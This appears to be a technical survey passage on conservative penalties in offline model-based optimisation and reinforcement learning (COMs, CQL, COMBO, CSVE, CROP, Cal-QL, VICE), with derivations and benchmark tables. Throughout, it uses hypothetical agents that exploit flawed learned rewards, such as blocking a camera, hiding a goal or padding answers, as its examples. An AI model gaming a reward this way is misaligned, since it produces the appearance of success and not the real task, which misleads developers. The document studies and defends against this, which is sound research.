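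$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a design $x_0$ and its measured value $y$ from the data.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, starting at $x_0$. The design reached at the end is the negative.
3. Update the model to fit $y$ at $x_0$, raise the score of $x_0$ and lower the score of the negative.
4. Adjust $\alpha$. It rises if the negatives outscore the data on average by more than a threshold $\tau$, and falls otherwise.

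Once training is over, the algorithm starts from the best recorded design, takes 50 ascent steps on the finished model and returns the result.

The fourth step means developers don't have to choose $\alpha$ for each task. With all measured values rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, one threshold (0.5) worked for all continuous tasks and another (2.0) for all discrete ones. A positive threshold also lets the model predict some improvement over the data, which the ascent needs to make progress. Although a higher threshold tolerates more overrating, higher thresholds surprisingly made the search more stable within the range that Trabucco and colleagues tried.

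With a large enough $\alpha$, the average score of the designs found by the ascent is provably no higher than their average true value. The proof relies on smoothness assumptions and an idealised model of neural network training, and the guarantee covers only the average. It can hold when nine designs are underrated and one is badly overrated, in which case choosing the design with the highest score means building the overrated one.

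Beckham and Pal (2023) make the link to energy-based models explicit in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*. COMs start at a data point and run the search for a limited number of steps, as contrastive divergence does, but they add no random noise. The search therefore moves toward the peaks of the score and produces less varied designs. COMs also use one network to predict both how good a design is and how plausible it is, and $\alpha$ divides the network's capacity between the two.

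Beckham and Pal tested this on points arranged in a spiral, with rewards that rise towards the centre. The centre is not on the spiral, so the best valid points are on the innermost part of the spiral. With $\alpha = 0$, the model's gradient pointed straight to the invalid centre. With $\alpha = 50$, it pointed to the spiral but was largely unaffected by the reward. Adding noise made the samples more varied, but none of the values they tried for $\alpha$ gave samples that were both valid and near the centre. Using two separate networks, one for reward and one for plausibility, did give such samples. This is a toy problem, but it shows the same conflict as the rare good route.

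### What the benchmarks measured

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven design tasks from Design-Bench. The tasks include designing superconducting materials, the body shapes of two simulated robots, DNA and protein sequences, and the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot. Each method produced 128 designs, and its result was the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs.

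COMs had the highest normalised average score, 0.985. Gradient ascent on the average of several models came second with 0.852, and plain gradient ascent on an ordinary regression model reached 0.750. COMs scored about 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method on the hopping robot, and were the only method to beat the best recorded design on every task. Exploitation was clearest on the Ant robot, where plain gradient ascent scored 0.293 although the data already contained a design that scored 0.565.

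The advantage of COMs varied by task. They came within one standard deviation of the best result on four of the seven tasks, as did an older method, model inversion networks. On one DNA task, plain gradient ascent scored higher than COMs (0.977 against 0.945), so the penalty hurt more than it helped there.

Counting only the best of 128 designs also assumes that someone can run 128 real tests. The median design was much weaker. For the hopping robot, it scored 0.375, while the best recorded controller scored 1.0. COMs still had the highest average median score, but only by a small margin, at 0.590 compared with 0.574 for model inversion networks.

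The most convincing result is that COMs held their true score for much longer than plain gradient ascent did. The plain method could find good designs if the researchers stopped it at the right step, but its true score soon fell if it continued. Developers can't see the true score while they search, so they wouldn't know when to stop it.

Sotirov, Paine and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested whether the penalty needs both its downward and its upward push. They trained a simulated quantum circuit on 100 small datasets from a one-dimensional function with many peaks. Either push alone gave worse designs than both together. The full penalty avoided very bad designs, but it did so by staying closer to the data.

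In a table, removing the upward push would lower every recorded score by $\alpha$. The scores in the four-state example would be 0.3, 0.97 and 0 instead of 0.4, 1.07 and 0.1, and their ranking would not change. The upward push therefore matters mainly in networks, where lowering the scores of the negatives also lowers the scores of nearby data.

### Small datasets and distant optima

Trabucco and colleagues warned that learned models overfit when data are scarce. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods using only the worst 1 percent of each dataset. COMs ranked 6.08 on average, behind plain gradient ascent at 5.17.

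| Task | COMs | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Ant body shape | 0.908 | 0.734 |
| D'Kitty body shape | 0.705 | 0.831 |
| DNA binding | 0.438 | 0.782 |
| RNA 1 | 0.279 | 0.475 |
| RNA 2 | 0.278 | 0.497 |
| RNA 3 | 0.293 | 0.317 |

The penalty still helped on Ant, where plain ascent had failed worst in the original tests, but hurt on every other task. On the DNA task, COMs scored 0.438 in all four runs. The search started from unlabelled designs in the full dataset, where the best value is almost exactly the same, so it probably made no progress. This may be because, when the data contain only poor designs, every good design is at least as rare as the rare route in the four-state example, and the penalty lowers its score along with those of the exploits.

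Fadhel and colleagues also object to fitting exact values, because a constant error doesn't change the ranking. They prefer to fit the differences in value between designs. Their objection applies to the regression term but not to the penalty, which is a difference between two averages, so a constant added to both cancels.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, likewise argue that a model needs to rank designs correctly but need not predict their values. They train on pairs, each with one design from the top fifth and one worse design. On a test function with three peaks, a regression model trained on the worst 60 percent of designs flattened the landscape and missed a peak, while the ranking model recovered all three. On five Design-Bench tasks, the ranking model had the best average place among seven recent methods. COMs were not in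 that comparison, but the ranking model scored 0.988 on the DNA task where COMs had scored 0.945 in 2021.

In the three-peak test, all the models made more ranking errors as the designs got further from the data. Lyu and colleagues derive an upper bound on this error that grows with the distance between the best designs and the data, and they conclude that at some distance no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions. But an upper bound only shows that errors may become large, so the experiments are better evidence for this conclusion than the theorem is.

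### Negatives from the current optimiser

COMs make new negatives for every update, which takes 50 extra gradient computations per update. Random designs or old negatives would not work well in their place, though either would take much less computation.

Random negatives rarely include an exploit. If blocked-camera frames make up one in a million possible images, a batch of 1,000 random images will contain one about once every 1,000 updates. In the four-state example, by contrast, 70 percent of the current agent's samples show a blocked camera.

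Old negatives don't include exploits the robot finds later. Once the blocked camera scores low, the robot may hold a plate in front of the lens instead. Last week's negatives contain no plates, so the plate keeps its high score. Those negatives also keep lowering the blocked camera's score, since there is no data to push it back up. And they hold the rare good route's score at 0.1 even after the robot has stopped overusing that route, whereas current samples would let the score recover.

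The negatives should also come from the same kind of search that will later use the score. Trabucco and colleagues run 50 gradient ascent steps in both training and the final search, so that the search stays in the region where the penalty was applied. Their results held up in tests with longer searches, but the guarantee doesn't cover those. A stronger optimiser, or one that starts from different designs, may find exploits that 50 steps of gradient ascent missed. For a reinforcement learning agent, the equivalent is to keep drawing negatives from the current policy throughout training.

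### Why shortcuts survive

Fresh negatives don't help much if the exploit is common in the data. Suppose labellers gave padded written answers an average score of 0.9 when they deserved 0.4, and a reward model learned to score them the same way. Padded answers make up 30 percent of the data and, after training, 60 percent of the agent's output. The ratio of the two shares is only 2, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the score drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Lowering it to 0.4 would take $\alpha = 0.5$, which would also cut the score of a rare good answer, with the same shares as the rare good route, from 1 to −3.5.

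The penalty can't correct a wrong rule learned from correct labels. The grid-world reward model treated a missing goal as a success. Its positives include frames in which the agent stands on the goal and hides it, and the negatives would include frames in which the goal has been removed. If the model's score depends only on whether a goal is visible, both kinds of frame get the same score, so the penalty lowers both scores or neither.

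## Conservative value functions in offline reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try the actions it misjudges, so nothing corrects its value estimates for actions missing from the data, and the Bellman update spreads those errors to the values of other states. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this by adding the contrastive penalty when training the value function.

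### One training step of CQL

CQL penalises unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Let $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ be the behaviour policy, meaning the share of each action among those recorded in state $s$. The main version of CQL minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim d}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]$$

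where $y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]$ is the Bellman target and $\pi$ is the policy that the agent is learning. A training step for a robot with continuous movements goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions and compute their targets.
2. For each recorded state, draw 10 actions at random and 10 from the current policy, and use them to estimate the log-sum-exp.
3. Change the value network a little to reduce the loss.
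4. Change the policy a little towards actions with higher values. Kumar and colleagues use a learning rate a tenth of the value network's, because one of their theorems requires the policy to change slowly.

In the mug robot example, when the mug is just above the rack, the recordings contain only lowering it, which has a value of 1. The network gives throwing it a value of 5, so throwing has 98 percent of the weight in the log-sum-exp. With $\alpha = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the value of throwing to 4.5 and raises the value of lowering the mug to 1.5. After six steps, lowering the mug has the higher value, at 2.8 compared with 2.6. By then the network also badly overestimates lowering the mug, because the penalty pushes up the value of the recorded action. That value falls back towards 1 only as the value of throwing keeps falling.

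### What the lower bound guarantees

CQL's best-known theorem concerns a version of the loss in which the negatives come from the policy itself. For every state in the data, with high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s,a)] \;\le\; V_\pi(s) - \alpha\,P(s) + E(s)$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the learned value function. $P(s)$ adds up the following quantity over the states the policy goes on to visit, with later ones discounted:

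$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

This term is zero if the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as in the data, and positive otherwise. $E(s)$ is the corresponding sum of sampling errors, which shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recordings. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is at most its true value.

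The penalty can still cause individual actions to be overrated. Suppose the recordings contain one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the policy takes each half the time. With $\alpha = 1$ and an episode that ends after this action, the penalty raises the common action's value by 0.44 and lowers the rare action's value by 4. The policy's average value falls by 1.78, as the theorem requires, even though the common action is now overrated. If the rare action was the right one, the agent will now probably avoid it.

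The required $\alpha$ grows as the policy gets closer to the data, because the penalty shrinks. For a policy that copies the data exactly, no $\alpha$ is large enough to offset sampling error. This error can be serious when outcomes are random. For example, if the data contain a single throw of the mug and it happened to land safely, throwing appears to work.

The derivation also assumes a table of values and at least some recordings of every action in every state, so it does not cover the throw that was never recorded. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and to an idealised model of neural network training, but not to ordinary deep networks. The "true value" is the value under the recorded rewards, so if a faulty reward model supplied those rewards, CQL will learn values that reflect its errors.

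A related theorem shows that CQL maximises the return in the environment as estimated from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. The resulting policy can be worse than the behaviour policy only by a bounded amount, which depends on how many samples the dataset contains of the states the resulting policy visits.

The bound held when Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and actual values on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The table shows the predicted value minus the actual value, so positive numbers are overestimates. BEAR, an earlier method, keeps the policy close to recorded actions. The "20 networks" method trains 20 value networks and uses the lowest prediction.

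| Hopper data | CQL | CQL without the upward push | 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

Even if training does not raise the values of recorded actions, the estimates stay below the true values, but they are then much too low.

### How CQL scored

Most results in this field come from D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets, mainly of simulated robots. Its scores run from about 0 for random movement to about 100 for an expert. Each robot has several datasets. The "random" dataset comes from random actions, "medium" from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" (or "mixed") from everything that agent did while learning, and "medium-expert" from both the partly trained agent and an expert.

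CQL did best on datasets that mix good and bad behaviour. On Hopper data that was part random and part expert, it scored 110.5, while the next best method scored 11.1. On medium-expert data for the two-legged Walker2d, the scores were 98.7 and 11.3. Earlier methods mostly had to estimate the behaviour policy first, which is difficult when several policies produced the data. With data from a single policy, CQL was usually about as good as the best earlier method.

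CQL was also the only method to make real progress in the harder mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine pieces of several recorded routes. It reached the goal in 61 and 54 percent of attempts on the two medium-sized mazes, compared with at most 8 percent for any other method. In the large mazes it succeeded in only about 15 percent of attempts, but no other method ever did. The penalty did not help on some tasks. On one pen-twirling task for a robot hand, copying the data scored 56.9, while the better of two CQL versions scored 40.3.

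In Atari games, CQL's lead was larger when there was less data. Trained on 1 percent of another agent's recordings, it scored 14,012 points in Q*bert, while the best alternative scored 384. With 10 percent, it still led in Q*bert, by 13,856 to 8,624, but fell slightly behind in Seaquest and Asterix.

### COMBO and simulated states

CQL does not penalise unfamiliar states, such as the mug balanced on the tap. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extends the penalty to such states with a world model trained on the recordings. The current policy acts in the world model, starting from recorded states, and the simulated states and actions become the negatives.

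Let $\rho$ be the distribution of simulated states and actions, and $d$ that of recorded ones. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_w}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{d}[Q(s,a)]\big)$$

where $d_w$ is a mixture of training data, with a share $w$ of recordings and the rest simulated. In simulated transitions, the world model supplies both the reward and the next state. With a table of values, the minimum is

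$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_w(s,a)}$$

The plain penalty pushes the score of a state missing from the recorded data down without limit, and the mixture in the denominator prevents this. If the simulated training data come from the current policy, the penalty lowers the score of a state that occurs only in simulation by exactly $\alpha/(1-w)$, or $2\alpha$ when real and simulated data have equal shares.

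The limit helps rare good behaviour, but it also protects some exploits. Applying the formula to the mug robot's four states shows both effects, if we treat each score as a one-step value and assume the world model gives the blocked camera a value of 1.4. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the blocked camera still has the highest score, at 1.2. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the goal overtakes it with 1.18 against 1.10, and the rare good route scores 0.75, compared with 0.10 under the plain penalty. But if the world model gave the blocked camera a value of 3, the goal would overtake it only when $\alpha$ exceeded 0.63, and the rare good route would then score about zero.

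The main theorem is that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's average learned value over the starting states is at most its average true value. This bound is weaker than CQL's, which holds in each recorded state, but Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it allows less pessimism. COMBO may even overestimate the value of some recorded states. A second theorem bounds how much worse the policy can be than the behaviour policy. In this bound, sampling error has weight $w$ and the world model's error has weight $1-w$, so developers can choose $w$ to rely more on the recorded data or the world model, if they know which is more accurate.

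COMBO's largest gains came on tasks that differed from the ones the recorded agents were learning. In one, the data showed HalfCheetah learning to run, and the researchers changed the rewards to favor jumping as high as possible. In another, a robot arm had learned to open a door and now had to close it. MOPO and MOReL, two earlier methods, also use a world model, but they lower the reward or end the simulation where the model's predictions seem uncertain.

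| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL | Best recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jumping | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 | 1,809 |
| Ant running at an angle | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 | 2,312 |
| Closing a door | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% | 100% |

CQL did worse at jumping than the best run already in the data, a clear case of too much pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour.

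COMBO had the highest score among the reinforcement learning methods on 9 of 12 standard D4RL datasets. Its published scores average 66.8, slightly above MOReL's 64.4 and well above CQL's 54.9. But on the random Walker2d dataset, COMBO scored 7.0 and MOReL scored 37.3.

### Penalising state values directly

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the penalty to $V(s)$ instead of $Q(s,a)$. Their method, CSVE, minimises

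$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[(V(s)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}[V(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[V(s)]\big)$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of states whose values training should lower. They prove that, for large enough $\alpha$, the average learned value over $\nu$ is at most the average true value. COMBO's theorem covers only the starting distribution, while this one allows any $\nu$ that meets one condition: every state in $\nu$ must also occur in the data. A mug on the tap does not meet it. The theorem therefore covers states that are rare in the recordings but not those that are missing from them, although the method exists largely for the missing ones.

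CSVE's practical algorithm takes a recorded state, picks an action from the current policy, predicts the next state with a world model and lowers that state's value. According to Chen and colleagues, this surrounds the dataset with low-value states. Predicting only one step keeps the world model's errors from accumulating, but the penalty never directly reaches states more than one step from the recorded data. CSVE also gives no guarantee about unfamiliar actions, so it trains the policy mainly to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than average for their state.

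On 15 D4RL datasets of simulated robots, CSVE averaged 74.8 and CQL 67.4. Hopper medium accounted for 40 percent of that lead. To check whether policy training explained the difference, Chen and colleagues combined CQL's values with policy training similar to CSVE's, and the average dropped to 60.6. But they also ran AWAC, which they describe as the special case of their method without the penalty. AWAC averaged 65.8, yet it scored higher than CSVE on 8 of the 15 datasets, and more than half of CSVE's average lead over AWAC came from HalfCheetah with expert data. These results make it hard to say how much of CSVE's success comes from penalising states.

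### CROP and the learned reward

The methods so far change the value function. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, change the reward model and leave the rest of the training alone. The reward model fits the recorded rewards $R$ while also keeping its scores for random actions low:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[(\hat r(s,a) - R(s,a))^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\;\bar a\sim u}\big[\hat r(s,\bar a)\big]$$

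Here $\bar a$ is a random action and $u$ is the uniform distribution it comes from. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat r(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{u(a)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

Li and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which only changes the scale of $\alpha$. An action that is half as common in the data gets twice the deduction. This loss has no term that raises rewards, so every reward falls, including those of common actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards, using recorded transitions and transitions simulated by a world model.

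CROP trains its reward model once, with random negatives, so the model cannot adapt to the agent's later behaviour. Random negatives work better here than they would for camera images, because the simulated robots in the tests have only a few joints, and 10 random actions per state cover the possibilities fairly well over many batches. Initially, the predicted reward for actions that never occur in the data fell towards minus infinity, which made training unstable. CROP solves this by passing the model's output through a smooth function that keeps it between the lowest and highest recorded rewards.

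They show the effect in a world with one state, where an action is a number between −1 and 1. The data contain 20,000 noisy rewards, mostly for actions around −0.5. Without the penalty, the reward model was accurate for actions below 0 and clearly wrong above 0.25, where data were sparse. As the penalty weight $\alpha$ increased, the model's scores fell everywhere, but most where data were sparsest. With evenly spread data, the penalty lowered the scores of all actions by nearly the same amount, until the largest $\alpha$ pushed some scores to their lower limit.

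In this example, the deduction can also make the agent choose a worse action, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. Under their reward formula, the best action is near 0.36, where there is little data, and earns about 0.59. The more common action, −0.1, earns 0.49. At $\alpha = 1$, the deduction is about 1 for the better action and 0.4 for the common one, so the agent will choose the common one. Li and colleagues note that as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the best policy under the learned reward is to pick whichever action is most common in the data.

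They also state that rarer actions always get a larger deduction in $Q$. That is true of the reward, but the proof doesn't establish it for $Q$, which includes the deductions on all later steps. A common action that leads to a state where the policy behaves unusually can get a larger deduction in $Q$ than a rare one.

CROP averaged 78.6 on 12 D4RL datasets, close to the best method's 79.9. COMBO averaged 66.8 in the same table, but CROP's lead over it is unreliable because COMBO's scores come from its original paper, which Chen and colleagues say used an older version of the datasets.

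### Choosing α

All these theorems hold "for large enough $\alpha$", so developers must find a value that is large enough but still lets the agent improve on the behavior in the data. Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of choosing $\alpha$.

The simple way to set $\alpha$ is to use a fixed value. The Atari experiments used 4 with 1 percent of the recordings, 1 with 10 percent and 0.5 with 20 percent. This fits the theory, in which the necessary $\alpha$ falls as the number of recordings rises.

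The other way adjusts $\alpha$ during training with a threshold $\tau$, as Conservative Objective Models do. Formally, $\alpha$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that enforces a constraint. Here the constraint is that the penalty term, which measures how far the values of all actions exceed those of recorded ones, must not go above $\tau$:

$$\min_Q \max_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] - \tau\Big) + \text{Bellman error}$$

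This did better than a fixed $\alpha$ of 5 on the standard robot tasks, and drastically better in the mazes.

But someone now has to choose $\tau$, and the right value depends on the size of the rewards. Kumar and colleagues set it to 10 for the standard robots and 5 for the kitchen and robot-hand tasks. In the mug example, where throwing the mug has a value of 5 and lowering it has a value of 1, the penalty term is 4.0. That is below both thresholds, so $\alpha$ would fall to zero and the robot would throw the mug.

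Ideally, developers would try several settings and keep the one whose policy works best, but offline learning doesn't allow this because running a policy produces new data. Yu and colleagues therefore try a few settings and keep the one with the lowest penalty term, which requires only the dataset. This detects overrated simulated behaviour but not excessive pessimism, since a setting that assigns very low values to all simulated behaviour will also have a low penalty term. Li and colleagues searched three values of $\alpha$ and two simulation lengths for each dataset. The values of $\alpha$ they chose range from 0.001 to 0.05, and differ by a factor of ten within HalfCheetah alone.

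Published scores for CQL itself vary a lot from one paper to another:

| Dataset | CQL's own paper | COMBO's comparison | CSVE's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 58.0 | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 48.6 | 48.6 | 88.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 26.7 | 32.6 | 83.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 62.4 | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| HalfCheetah random | 35.4 | 35.4 | 17.5 |

Tuning is only one possible reason the published CQL scores differ. CSVE's comparison uses a newer version of the datasets and CQL runs by other researchers, and its Hopper medium score has a standard deviation of 28.5. COMBO's comparison cites the original paper for its CQL scores, so its 86.6 probably comes from a different version of the datasets. Many of these differences are larger than the reported margins of new methods over CQL. On Hopper medium, COMBO's lead over CQL is 11 points with one published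 score and 39 with the other.

### Too much pessimism

A value function that is too low everywhere can still rank actions correctly, so the agent may do well as long as it learns only from the fixed dataset. The low values cause problems when developers let the agent continue learning by acting.

Suppose offline training assigns a value of −20 to lowering the mug and −25 to throwing it, when the true values are 1 and 0. The ranking is right. When the robot begins to practise, it throws the mug a few times while exploring. Each throw earns 0, far more than predicted. If each update moves the value a tenth of the way to the target, throwing has a higher value than lowering after three updates. The robot then prefers to throw mugs, unlearning what the dataset taught it, until it happens to try lowering one again.

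*Cal-QL* (2023) avoids this by limiting how far the penalty can push a value down. It compares each value with $V_\beta(s)$, the value of the behaviour policy, which developers can estimate from the recorded returns:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\{Q(s,a),\,V_\beta(s)\}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The penalty lowers an action's value only while that value is above $V_\beta(s)$, because below that point the maximum no longer depends on $Q$. If the recorded behaviour is worth 0.8 on average with the mug above the rack, the penalty lowers the throw's value from 5 to 0.8 and no further. The robot still prefers to lower the mug, which is worth 1. If it later tries a throw, the result is worse than predicted, and the throw's value falls again.

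The limit works because the best recorded action is always at least as good as the average one. The difference between them is small when the data are uniformly good. If every recording shows a success, $V_\beta$ is 1, and throwing the mug can keep the same value as lowering it. Only the upward push on recorded actions then separates the two values.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now add CQL's penalty to other systems. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) uses it to train teams of agents on several tasks from recorded data. Each agent's value function also depends on a learned code for the skill the agent is using. The negatives, which are the actions whose values the penalty lowers, can be random.

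Another such use is zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on recordings without rewards and must then pursue whatever reward someone specifies, with no further training. Its value function also takes a task description as input, so it can overrate an unrecorded action under any possible task. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2024) adds a CQL-style penalty over many randomly drawn tasks, and reports better results than the same methods without the penalty when the dataset is small or lacks variety.

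Other work tries to make a smaller penalty sufficient. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the penalty but replace the one-step Bellman target with one that also uses the rewards recorded further along the same run. In the usual form of Peng's Q(λ), the target at step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s_{t+1},a)] + \lambda\,G_{t+1}\big]$$

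where $\lambda$ is the weight of the recorded future. Go back to the chain of four states, where the false value of the throw gave the state before it a target of 4.5 instead of 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the target is 1.98, because the throw's false value now has only 30 percent of the weight. The other 70 percent goes to a recorded run in which the robot lowered the mug. The penalty has less error left to correct.

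Kim and Oh report that their method consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL and also helps agents that later learn by acting. They prove that its policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy and close to the best possible, which they say earlier conservative methods could not achieve. However, the longer target pulls the values towards those of the behaviour policy, so if the recorded robot usually fumbled after picking up the mug, the learned value of picking it up will be too low for a robot that no longer fumbles.

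## Robot rewards trained against the agent's own states

Developers who have only photographs of a finished task, or videos of people doing it, can still train a reward model if they have other states to contrast with these examples. The robot produces many such states while it learns.

Suppose developers train a success classifier once, on 1,000 photographs of the mug in the rack and 1,000 frames of random arm movement. The gripper is next to the rack in every photograph, but random movement almost never takes it there. The classifier can therefore separate the two sets by the gripper's position and ignore the mug, so the robot learns to hold an empty gripper beside the rack. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that the extent of such exploitation depends strongly on the negative examples, and that only a set covering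 the whole state space would prevent it. Developers cannot collect such a set of camera images in advance.

### Every visited state becomes a negative

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, collect the negatives during training instead. Their method, VICE, works in rounds:

1. The user supplies examples of success, such as photographs of the mug in the rack. These are the positives.
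2. The robot acts with its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The classifier trains to tell the success examples from the recorded states, all of which count as negatives.
4. The policy trains on the updated classifier's output, and the process returns to step 2.

When the robot holds its empty gripper beside the rack, those frames become negative examples. The gripper's position then no longer distinguishes the negative examples from the success examples, so the classifier has to rely on another difference, such as the mug. Nobody has to notice or label the exploit. The classifier acts as a contrastive penalty, with the success examples serving as the trusted data.

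VICE also lets the user choose what the robot should maximise. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability of success at step $t$, one option adds up $\log p_t$, which asks for success at every step. Another maximises the probability of success at least once:

$$1 - \prod_t (1-p_t)$$

In a test with hand-written probabilities, a simulated HalfCheetah robot had to reach a target position. Its closest distance to the target averaged 0.97 with the second option and 2.01 with the first. But the second option can magnify a small error. If a state is wrongly assigned a success probability of 0.1 and the robot stays there for 50 steps, the formula gives a 99.5 percent chance of success, because it treats the steps as independent.

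Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movement. In Maze, a point had to travel through a small maze seen from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. In Pusher, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better. In each cell, the first number is for success at every step and the second is for success at least once.

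| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 / 3.93 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 1.61 / 1.01 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

In Maze, the difference between VICE and the fixed classifier was no larger than the variation between runs. In Ant, the fixed classifier did not help, and with the second option the robot ended up further from the goal, on average, than where it started. The Pusher result is the clearest because its runs varied by only about 0.01.

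Training with VICE also worked better than training on the true success signal in Pusher and, less reliably, in Ant. That signal is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, so the robot learns nothing from it until it first reaches the goal. The classifier's output rose as the robot approached the goal, so the robot could learn from it earlier.

### What an ideal classifier outputs

Let $p_{\text{goal}}(s)$ be a state's share of the success examples and $p_{\text{policy}}(s)$ its share of the robot's own states. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both and outputs $D(s)$, the part of its loss that involves $s$ is

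$$-p_{\text{goal}}(s)\log D(s) - p_{\text{policy}}(s)\log(1-D(s))$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{goal}}/D = p_{\text{policy}}/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(s)}{p_{\text{goal}}(s)+p_{\text{policy}}(s)}$$

The success examples never include a blocked camera, so the formula gives 0 for that state once the robot has visited it. If an exploit is in neither the examples nor the robot's visited states, the formula gives 0/0 and the network extrapolates as before. The robot therefore has to find each exploit once before VICE can correct it.

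VICE labels every state the robot visits as a negative, including its real successes, so the reward for success shrinks as the robot succeeds more often. If every success example shows the mug in the rack and the robot spends 1 percent of its time in that state, the formula gives an output of 0.99 for it. The output drops to 0.67 when the robot spends half its time there, and to 0.5 when the robot's states match the examples exactly and the classifier can no longer tell them apart. A mug in the rack still scores higher than a blocked camera.

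The output falls further for successes that are rare among the examples. Suppose 90 percent of the photographs show the mug on the upper shelf and 10 percent on the lower shelf, while the robot's states include the upper shelf 10 percent of the time and the lower shelf 40 percent. The output is then 0.9 for the upper shelf and 0.2 for the lower, although both shelves are equally good. If no photograph shows the lower shelf, the output for it is 0, the same as for a blocked camera.

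VICE compensates for part of this effect. Its classifier has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

where $f$ is the learned part and $\pi(a|s)$ is the known probability that the policy takes that action. When the robot becomes more likely to take a good action, $\pi$ rises and $D$ falls, but $f$ need not change. In theory, $f$ ends up as the logarithm of the success probability even though $D$ has fallen to one half.

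This correction accounts for how likely the policy is to choose each action, but not for how often it visits each state. At the optimum, $e^{f}$ equals the state-action pair's share of the examples divided by $p_{\text{policy}}(s)$, so $f$ still falls as the robot visits a state more often. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their justification is approximate because it ignores changes in how often the policy visits each state.

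### Asking a person about the highest score

Singh and colleagues also have the robot question a user at fixed intervals. It shows the user the state that has scored highest since the last question, and the user says whether that state is a success. Singh and colleagues first tried a common active-learning rule, asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, but it worked poorly. The questions were meant to find false successes, and a robot that maximises its score will mostly end up in the highest-scoring states.

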